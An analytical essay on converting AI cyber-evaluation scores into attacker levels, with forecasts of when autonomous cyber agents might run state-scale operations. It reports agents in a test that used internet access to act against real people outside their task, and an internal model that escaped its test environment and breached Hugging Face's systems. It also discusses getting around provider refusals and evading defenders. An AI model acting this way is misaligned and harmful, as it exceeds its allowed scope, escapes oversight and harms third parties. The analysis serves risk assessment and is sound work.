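The feasibility of human intelligence threats also depends on what the attacker wants to steal. For research know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts rated these threats as highly feasible at every level, even OC1. In RAND's 2024 scores for model weights, bribery and extortion rate only 1 at OC1 and OC2. The difference makes sense because an employee can reveal a training technique in conversation or a conference talk, but can't pass on a file of several terabytes that way.

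### What undefended tests leave out

In a cyber range, a model starts inside an undefended network and can set off alerts without penalty, so it does not have to gain initial access or avoid detection. For this reason, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* did not establish whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

Starting inside the network removes the work of getting in and the chance of failing to. An analyst can account for this by adding initial access to the estimate as a separate item, with its own hours and success rate.

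The lack of defenders on the range is harder to correct for because it lowers the hours an expert needs but raises the model's success rate. Suppose an expert needs 20 hours to take over an unwatched network and 60 hours (an invented figure) to do it undetected. The range's 20-hour baseline understates the value of a model that can work undetected, since that model replaces 60 hours of work. But a model that succeeds on the range only because nobody is watching might replace none, so no single multiplier converts range hours into hours of undetected work.

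Stealth may also lag behind other skills, since GPT-6 Astra did much worse on evasion than on network attack in Irregular's tests.

After the Mythos Preview tests, the AI Security Institute said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy, which it built afterwards, has stronger controls, but no security team was watching that network either. Even the perfect score there is therefore little evidence of whether a model can avoid detection.

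Test conditions can also hold a model back. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which agents were given internet access because real attackers would have it. In a few runs, the agents used it to act against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and, before resuming, tightened its controls on internet access, which are sensible in a laboratory but which an attacker wouldn't impose.

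### Tests with a defender present

A few tests in 2026 put an AI defender on the same network as an AI attacker. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an attacking agent on several networks, first alone and then against a defending agent. The defender could tighten security settings, watch for intrusions and respond during the attack.

Three arrangements were tested on the smaller networks: a single defender at a critical point, a separate defender on every machine, and one defender with full control of all the machines. The table shows the most effective arrangement for the first two networks, and a defender running on Claude Opus 4.6 for the other two.

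| Network | Attacker alone | With a defender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | All flags captured | None |
| 30 machines | All flags captured | None |
| Military intelligence exercise | All 16 machines compromised | None |
| Company exercise | 11 of 13 machines compromised | 45% fewer, with progress three times slower |

Across these tests, the attacker's success with a defender present ranged from 0 to 55 percent of what it had achieved alone. If the same range applied to The Last Ones, the 20-hour company network, a model that always completed it unopposed would replace 0 to 11 hours of expert labor against a defender. The networks are different, so this only illustrates how much the estimate could change.

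In the company exercise, the attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines whether the defender was Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a small, weaker model. Alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did and removed malware that Opus 4.6 had left in place, but it failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out of the system.

The results probably make defense look more effective than it would be in practice. Attacks on the smaller networks were limited to 60 minutes, whereas a real intruder can return later. Few companies have an agent dedicated to defense with full control of every machine. The AI attackers also predate GPT-6. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops security AI, or for the company that supplied the two exercises, so they have a commercial interest in showing that defended ranges are useful.

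Using 55 percent, or any other figure from the study, as a standard discount would therefore be a mistake. But the study shows that a perfect score on an undefended network can fall to zero when the same network has a competent defender.

*Synthetic APTs* (2026) measures stealth as the time between an attacker's first observable action and the defender's first sign of detection. The attacking agent, running on Opus 4.6, imitated five advanced hacking groups, and the defender had a 30-minute head start. Evaluators could report this time alongside expert-hours. If a stage takes ten hours and defenders usually notice after two, the attacker has to do the last eight hours of work while defenders may be trying to stop it.

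### What the AI itself requires

Replacing people with a model also creates requirements that RAND's definitions don't include. The attacker needs uninterrupted access to a capable model, computing power to run it, and software that connects it to hacking tools.

A company that hosts a model can refuse requests or close an account in the middle of an operation. Anthropic has updated Claude's built-in classifiers, programs that flag suspicious use, to detect the highest-risk attackers. The Zero Energy success rates do not reflect such interference, because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. An attacker using the public version might spend extra hours getting around refusals, or lose access to the model partway through.

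Even defenders can lose access to AI models while responding to an attack. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Commey, the response team first asked commercial models to analyze the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, a downloadable model that it ran itself.

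Attackers can also switch to a downloadable model, since nobody can cut off their access to it, but these models are somewhat less capable. Commey cites AISI's estimate that the best downloadable models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

The largest of them also need a lot of hardware. The developer of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models. If each accelerator cost $3 an hour to rent (an invented price), all 64 would cost $192 an hour. An OC1 budget would pay for about five hours and an OC2 budget for a little over two days. Running the accelerators nonstop for a four-month OC3 operation would cost about $560,000, more than half of that level's budget.

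A cluster of that size could run many agents at once, which would spread the cost. Instead of renting the whole cluster, the attacker could pay a hosting company to run the model, but would then depend on a provider again. Smaller models need neither a cluster nor a hosting company, but they are even less capable. The larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, for instance, runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

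A model's test score reflects both the model and the connecting software. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation understates the risk, and that analysts should assess the whole system, including its tools and how independently it can act. The university penetration test supports this, since GPT-5's results varied with the agent software it used.

This software is probably the easiest of the AI's requirements to meet. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe it as relatively cheap and straightforward to build, and warn that it could let small teams or even individuals get more out of publicly available models.

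### Do the omissions matter less for criminals?

Commey objects to treating AISI's prices as the cost of an attack, because they cover only the use of the model and leave out the operators' labor, access to the target and the work of obtaining computing power. The $85 for a run on the company network therefore wouldn't cover an attack on a real company. Commey adds that an attack also involves choosing a target, staying in its systems and avoiding discovery, and that benchmarks measure only the start of this process.

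The missing items cost some attackers more than others. Attackers at OC2 and OC3 can already buy some of what they need from criminal markets, such as the ransomware that SaferAI's example crew gets from a larger group. Commey notes that organized criminals may also be able to buy access to hosted models through intermediaries. AI labor may produce some of the remaining inputs, especially initial access to a network.

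RAND's scores support this for OC2, since none of the gain over OC1 comes from position. The support is weaker for OC3, where position accounts for 37 percent of the gain. However, six of the 15 position points come from bribery and extortion, which a criminal group with money can attempt.

The Hugging Face intrusion is the strongest evidence that AI can obtain access without a human expert. OpenAI traced it mainly to an internal research model being used in cyber tests with reduced safeguards. According to Booz Allen, the model found new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's live systems.

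In this attack, OpenAI supplied the model and the computing power, which a criminal would have had to find elsewhere. It also left more than 17,000 recorded events for investigators to study. The attack shows that a model can get into a real network, but it is poor evidence that a model can stay there unnoticed.

Booz Allen also reports that a leading model independently carried out every stage of an attack on a real network, from studying the target to taking control. The firm sells cybersecurity services and uses the result to argue for faster investment in them, so its interpretation deserves some caution. Still, both this result and the Hugging Face case suggest that models are becoming able to break in.

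Skeptics quoted by Epoch AI in June pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release hadn't led to a catastrophe. Missing inputs could explain that, but so could the provider's safeguards, the short time since release, or attacks that hadn't become known. The Hugging Face intrusion followed within weeks, though it came from a company's own tests rather than from criminals.

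Labor hours still omit much of what an attacker needs to reach OC4 or OC5. Position accounts for 33 of the 60 points gained between OC3 and OC5, and none of the AI cases described here involved placing a spy, entering a building or intercepting communications. A criminal group could use AI agents to match the 192,000 hours of an OC4 operation and still lack most of what distinguishes a state operation. Nobody has measured how long such a group would need to acquire the rest.

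The omissions matter much less for states that already run operations at these levels. They have spent years building relay networks and access, which they can reuse at little extra cost. If a shortage of skilled operators limits how many attacks they can make, every hour of labor a model replaces helps them immediately. The same 20,000 hours of replaced labor could therefore let a state run more OC4 operations without enabling a crime group to run even one.

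## Comparing the total with an attacker level

An analyst can compare the labor an AI replaces with an attacker level by working out how many people an operation at that level would still need. The example here uses invented percentages and an OC3 operation of 6,400 hours, or ten people working for four months.

Suppose the tests cover half of the operation's labor, and the model succeeds at 80 percent of that half. People do everything else, including the tasks the model fails. They also supervise the model, which takes 15 percent of the time an expert would need to do the work the model completes.

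6,400 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2,560 hours completed by the model

2,560 × 0.15 = 384 hours of supervision

2,560 − 384 = 2,176 hours saved

That leaves 4,224 hours of work for people, enough to occupy 6.6 people for four months. If the tests covered 90 percent of the labor and the model succeeded at 95 percent of that share, the operation would need 2.7 people.

| | 50% coverage, 80% success | 90% coverage, 95% success |
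|---|---|---|
| Hours the model completes | 2,560 | 5,472 |
| Supervision | 384 | 821 |
| Hours saved | 2,176 | 4,651 |
| Hours left for people | 4,224 | 1,749 |
| People needed for four months | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| Running cost at $1.30 per expert-hour | $3,300 | $7,100 |
| Running cost at $35 | $90,000 | $192,000 |
| Running cost at $100 | $256,000 | $547,000 |

The two lower prices come from the AI Security Institute's 20-hour company network. The $1.30 is the cost of the cheapest successful run at Opus prices. The $35 is the estimated $700 cost per success with Claude Mythos Preview, including failed runs, divided by 20 hours. The $100 is an invented figure that allows for the possibility that longer tasks cost more per hour.

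An OC3 crew with a $1 million budget could afford any of these bills, but paying them wouldn't always be worthwhile. A Russian expert earns $14 an hour, so the 2,176 saved hours are worth about $30,000, and the model saves money only if it costs less than about $12 per expert-hour. At a US tester's rate of $60 an hour, the limit is about $51.

Even if the model covered the whole operation and never failed, supervision at 15 percent would take 960 hours, six times the labor in an OC2 operation. Supervision would have to fall to 2.5 percent for a lone attacker to run the operation in OC2's 160 hours.

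### Which input matters most

The whole calculation fits in one line:

people needed = 10 × (1 − coverage × success rate × (1 − supervision share))

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at 50, 80 and 15 percent.

| Input | Range | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 10% to 90% | 9.3 to 3.9 |
| Success rate | 50% to 95% | 7.9 to 6.0 |
| Supervision share | 50% to 5% | 8.0 to 6.2 |
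| Length of the operation | 3 to 6 months | 6.6 in every case |

Coverage changes the answer most, but only because analysts know least about it. In the formula, doubling the coverage has the same effect as doubling the success rate. Repeated runs can narrow down a success rate, but nobody has published a breakdown of the hours in an OC3 operation. A test of exploitation alone might cover 10 percent of an average attack, so the low end of the range is plausible.

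A headcount is a more robust result than a total in hours because it doesn't depend on how long the operation lasts. A longer operation contains more work for everyone, including the model, so the number of people stays the same while the hours saved rise from 1,632 in three months to 3,264 in six.

The crew needs 9.8 people if every input is at its worst and 1.9 if every input is at its best, but both extremes are unlikely. If the three percentages are independent and every value in their ranges is equally likely, the average is 7.4 people with a standard deviation of 1.4, so most combinations give between six and nine. Reporting only "6.6 people" would hide that the same evidence is compatible with a crew of four or nine.

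The success rate must also come from a test that matches the work being estimated. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3 Codex used multi-stage scenarios as well as short "atomic" tasks in network security, vulnerability research and evasion. An analyst can use the short-task score in the formula only if someone has already divided the work into short tasks. If the model has to plan the sequence itself, the analyst needs the scenario score.

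### Three ways to match a total to a level

An analyst still has to choose which of RAND's columns to compare the result with, and the choice can change the attacker level. Suppose a lone attacker with no servers or other infrastructure spends 150 hours over about four weeks supervising a model, which completes 1,000 expert-hours of work at $5 per expert-hour.

| Rule | Comparison | Level |
|---|---|---|
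| Labor alone | 850 hours saved, against 160 hours for OC2 and 6,400 for OC3 | OC3 |
| Budget alone | $5,000 spent, against $1,000 for OC1 and $10,000 for OC2 | OC2 |
| Every input at once, with the scarcest setting the level | No prior infrastructure or access | OC1 |

The labor rule shows what kind of team the attack used to require. It is the right rule for describing how much work a model can do, but it bases the attacker's level on only one of the five columns.

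When the analyst applies the budget rule to running costs, a price cut can lower an attack's level without changing what the victim faces. At $35 per expert-hour, the same attack would cost $35,000 and count as OC3, but at $5 it would count as OC2. Using the replacement cost avoids this. The 850 saved hours are worth between $12,000 and $204,000 at the pay rates used earlier, so the attack stays at OC3. But these values are just the labor rule expressed in dollars, and they are comparable with RAND's budgets only if those include wages.

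Requiring an attacker to match a level on every input is closest to RAND's definitions, which describe people, time, money, infrastructure and access together. Applied strictly, this rule rates the attacker in the example too low, at OC1, when renting a few servers for a small sum would raise it to OC2. A sensible version first lets the attacker buy what its budget allows in the time available, then rates it by its scarcest input. That puts this attacker at OC2, because a few thousand dollars and four weeks won't produce the "major cyberattack infrastructure" of an OC3 group. The fairest description is an OC2 attacker with an unusual amount of labor.

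Duration needs separate treatment because it affects more than the number of hours worked. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that a patient attacker can wait for good conditions and learn from failed attempts. The taxonomy uses figures from the security company Mandiant on how long intruders were inside a network before detection. About 42 percent of intrusions lasted a week or less, another 20 percent lasted 8 to 30 days, and 12 percent lasted more than six months.

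About three-fifths of intrusions would fit within OC2's "several weeks", but duration alone is a poor way to classify them. It is measured only from when the intruder gets in, so it misses the preparation, and a short stay may mean a clumsy intruder or a very efficient one. The taxonomy itself uses the figures as a rough proxy.

### From a time horizon to OC3

The most explicit published link between time horizons and RAND's levels is a March 2026 forecast of when "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" could appear. These are AI systems that could run an entire operation, at OC3 or above, for weeks or months without human supervision. The forecast uses OC3 as the minimum because attacks of that size are campaigns that matter to states rather than opportunistic attacks. It gives the example of the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier.

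As a mark for when such agents become feasible, the forecast uses a 50 percent time horizon of one month, which it counts as 192 hours. It then assumes that horizons keep doubling at a steady rate:

months to go = doubling time × log₂(192 ÷ current horizon)

The software projection starts from GPT-5.2's 6 hours 34 minutes in December 2025 and uses a doubling time of seven months. Reaching 192 hours takes 4.9 doublings, or 34 months, which gives late 2028. The hacking projection starts from 1 hour 20 minutes in mid-2025 and uses a doubling time of eight months. That takes 7.2 doublings, or 57 months, which gives the second quarter of 2030. Software tasks stand in for skills such as setting up servers and connecting agents securely. An autonomous agent would need both sets of skills, so the later date applies.

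The eight-month figure was already out of date when the forecast appeared, so the next table also uses 4.7 months, from the AI Security Institute, and 5.7 months, which The Decoder reports from Lyptus Research. Lyptus's two horizons for GPT-5.3 Codex, 3.1 hours with the smaller token budget and 10.5 hours with the larger one, are newer starting points. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is dated February 5, so both starting points use that date.

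| Starting horizon | Doublings to 192 hours | Doubling every 4.7 months | Every 5.7 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour 20 minutes, mid-2025 | 7.2 | Spring 2028 | Late 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 3.1 hours, February 2026 | 6.0 | Mid-2028 | Late 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 10.5 hours, February 2026 | 4.2 | Autumn 2027 | Early 2028 | Late 2028 |

The doubling time affects the hacking date more than the starting horizon does, and the newer estimates of it bring that date forward by one to two and a half years. A larger token budget raises the same model's starting horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5, which brings the date forward by eight to ten months at the two faster doubling rates. The table also mixes reliability levels, since the institute measured its 4.7-month doubling time at 80 percent and the starting horizons are for 50 percent.

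Even the earliest date in the table may be too late. The AI Security Institute has since estimated an 80 percent horizon of about 14 hours for the best models with 50 million tokens. Using the software slope of 0.7, the 50 percent horizon would be about 100 hours, less than one doubling below the mark. With a slope of 1, it would be 56 hours, a little under two doublings below. Software horizons have also grown faster than forecast. The trend of doubling every seven months implies a horizon of about 21 hours by December 2026, but recent models can finish tasks that take people a working week. If the mark is a good one, agents capable of OC3 operations are probably months rather than years away.

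### Why one long task isn't ten people's work

The mark is hard to defend as a measure of labor, because a 192-hour task contains 3 percent of the labor in a 6,400-hour operation. It is easier to defend if a horizon measures difficulty and an operation consists of many tasks that different agents can do at the same time. Ten copies of an agent that can handle a month of one person's work might then replace ten people.

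Whether that is true depends on how finely the operation can be divided. The table applies METR's formula to a model with a 192-hour horizon, again with a slope of 0.7.

| How the 6,400 hours are divided | Success rate for each piece | Hours completed on average |
|---|---|---|
| One piece of 6,400 hours | 8% | 500 |
| 40 pieces of 160 hours | 53% | 3,400 |
| 160 pieces of 40 hours | 75% | 4,800 |

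The same horizon therefore replaces between a twelfth and three-quarters of the labor, before counting the labor of supervision. Those averages assume that people can redo the failed pieces, but a fully autonomous system has nobody to do that. If all 40 month-long pieces had to succeed at the first attempt, the chance of completing the operation would be almost zero. With three independent attempts at each piece it would be about 1 percent, and with ten it would be 98 percent. The forecast's mark could therefore be roughly right if the attacker can keep retrying, but much too low otherwise.

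The forecast partly acknowledges this, noting that some steps allow only one attempt and so need higher reliability. Requiring 80 percent reliability at 192 hours would add 2.9 doublings, or 13 to 23 months at the rates in the earlier table. The forecast also considers a six-month horizon, which would delay its dates to between 2030 and early 2032. It describes the exercise as a rough sketch and warns that the tests barely cover long-term stealth or coordination between agents.

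The paper is less careful when it compares horizons with the length of real attacks. It compares a six-hour horizon with figures such as 48 minutes for an intruder to reach a second machine and about four days to release ransomware, and concludes that models should already be useful for smaller objectives. That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't support it, because the attack figures are elapsed times rather than hours of labor.

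Hardware could also keep an OC3 group from using such a system. The forecast suggests that criminal syndicates would be more likely to run one if it needed only about 50 to 200 H100 chips, which are widely used for AI. At the earlier invented price of $3 per chip-hour, running that many chips continuously for four months would cost between $440,000 and $1.75 million. The upper figure is more than an OC3 budget, even though the system would supply an OC3 operation's labor.

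### Asking experts how AI changes the number of attacks

SaferAI's study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, keeps each attacker at a fixed level instead of converting scores into hours. It estimates how AI would change four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the harm from each success. Multiplying the four gives the expected harm per year.

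The study applies this to nine scenarios:

- OC1: phishing that diverts a company's payments
- OC2: data theft with purchased passwords, and phishing to steal passwords for resale
- OC3: attacks that knock services offline, and ransomware against small and large firms
- OC4: sabotage of small and large electric utilities
- OC5: espionage against a weapons manufacturer

For the ransomware scenario with small firms, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They saw tasks of increasing difficulty from two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, a set of real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. For each task, the experts assumed that attackers had an AI able to solve it and all the easier ones, and then estimated the effect on the attacks. Each estimate included a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and the expert's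 confidence that the truth lay between them. Each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten quantities with five tasks for each. The experts then discussed their reasoning in a workshop and estimated everything again, a procedure known as a Delphi study.

This took too long to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so SaferAI gave those to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

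The simulated experts also gave estimates for the small-firm ransomware scenario. The table shows their most likely values, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets. "2025 AI" means the best systems when SaferAI did the work. "Benchmarks solved" means an AI that can do every task in both benchmarks, which is probably closer to today's models.

| | Without AI | 2025 AI | Benchmarks solved |
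|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Harm per year | About $100 million | $103 million ($9 million–$1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million–$2.9 billion) |

The highest estimate of harm with 2025 AI is about 200 times the lowest, and the low estimates for the number of groups and attempts are below the figures without AI. The human experts expected much larger increases in harm than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. They also disagreed more as the tasks got harder, at least about the number of attackers, the number of attacks and the cost of each.

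Some of the human experts' answers were hard to interpret. One expert gave a value only a third of the figure without AI, and another gave the same answer for every task, however difficult. SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions and offers them mainly so experts can see where they disagree. Comparisons between scenarios may be more reliable, though eight of the nine scenarios rely entirely on simulated experts.

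The reasons behind the estimates are more useful than the numbers. In the worked example, saving labor would let a ten-person crew run 1.5 to 3.7 times as many operations, but the simulated experts' most likely figure for attempts rises by only a quarter, even with both benchmarks solved. Human experts who doubted a large increase argued that crews might not want to attack more often, because more attacks would attract attention. The simulated experts also cited a lack of infrastructure. When estimating the number of groups, some human experts thought the hardest part of joining the ransomware trade was getting accepted by an established supplier. One such supplier, LockBit, had asked newcomers for a one-bitcoin deposit.

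A crew may not spend every hour it saves on more attacks. It might instead take on harder victims, use fewer people or work less.

### More attacks or more capable attackers?

Irregular argues that easing the shortage of expert attackers will mainly increase the volume of attacks. On this view, a model matters if it speeds up the steps that used to be delayed for lack of a specialist, even if it doesn't carry out a whole attack. A security team could then fail because its analysts can't keep up with the alerts, even if the attackers it faces are no more capable than before.

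The worked example partly supports this. Its savings would let an OC3 crew run more operations, but are far too small for one person to run an OC3 operation alone. The pattern is broadly similar in SaferAI's ransomware scenarios, where AI increases the number of groups attacking small firms but hardly changes the number attacking large ones.

That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because SaferAI's method multiplies the number of attacks that already happen, so it struggles with attackers who have never attempted a certain kind of target. In its own example, an amateur targeting a uranium plant, the starting number is zero, so any multiple of it is zero. Such a method will tend to show more attacks of familiar kinds and miss attackers who move up a level. Even so, in the electric utility scenarios, the simulated experts expected the number of attackers to grow faster for large utilities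 than for small ones.

The strongest evidence for a change of level comes from the bottom of the scale. Sperisen and colleagues found that agents have put the hardest challenges from RAND's trial within reach of novices. An amateur who can now do a professional's work has moved up a level, at least in skill. Irregular doesn't deny such effects in its own article, where it expects attackers to succeed more often at complex attacks on large organizations.

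Cheap labor also reaches new attackers quickly. The downloadable model GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the leading models on the AI Security Institute's short tasks. Within half a year, a downloadable model may be able to do for thousands of others what a leading model does for a few well-connected groups.

A victim may find it hard to tell whether attackers have become more numerous or more capable. If one OC3 group has a 5 percent chance of breaking into a company, the chance that at least one of ten such groups gets in is about 40 percent if they try independently. The company's risk is about eight times higher, although no attacker has become more capable. The increase would be smaller if all ten groups used the same model and failed for the same reasons.

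AI is likely to move amateurs up RAND's scale. Access and state powers matter more at the higher levels, so above OC3 the main effect should be more operations by the states that already have them. Irregular's argument therefore applies well to established crews and states, but poorly to beginners.

AI companies haven't settled which effect their safety thresholds should measure. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most thresholds concern help for people with little expertise, or attacks that run without human involvement, and few cover highly skilled groups. The forum says it is an open question how to treat help that is small for each attacker but adds up across many novices, as opposed to help that lets a single attacker carry out a very large attack. A headcount such as "6.6 people instead of ten" is relevant to the single attacker, but measuring the combined effect across novices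 also requires an estimate of how many people would use the model.

### What a published conversion should state

The Frontier Model Forum asks companies to state the assumptions in their threat models, including the tools, skills and resources that an attack requires. For a conversion from test results to an attacker level, the following details would let someone else check the result or redo it with different assumptions:

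- the model version, the agent software, the token budget for each attempt, and whether safeguards were on
- the number of runs, the success rate for each kind of task, and whether a 50 or 80 percent horizon is in use
- where the expert-hours came from: timed professionals, competition results or estimates
- whether the tests had active defenders, and whether the model started inside the network
- the hours assigned to the attacker level, how the analyst interpreted terms such as "several months", and whether the level describes one operation or everything a group can do
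- the kinds of work in the operation, the share of its labor that the tests cover, and how the analyst counted the rest
- the supervision time, and whether it takes an expert or a novice
- the running cost per success, the replacement cost with its hourly rate, and whether the attacker's budget includes wages
- the matching rule, and which infrastructure and access the attacker already has
- whether the claim is that one attacker can do more, that more attackers can do the same, or both
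- the result as a range, with the input that moves it most
- the date of the tests, and the doubling time behind any forecast
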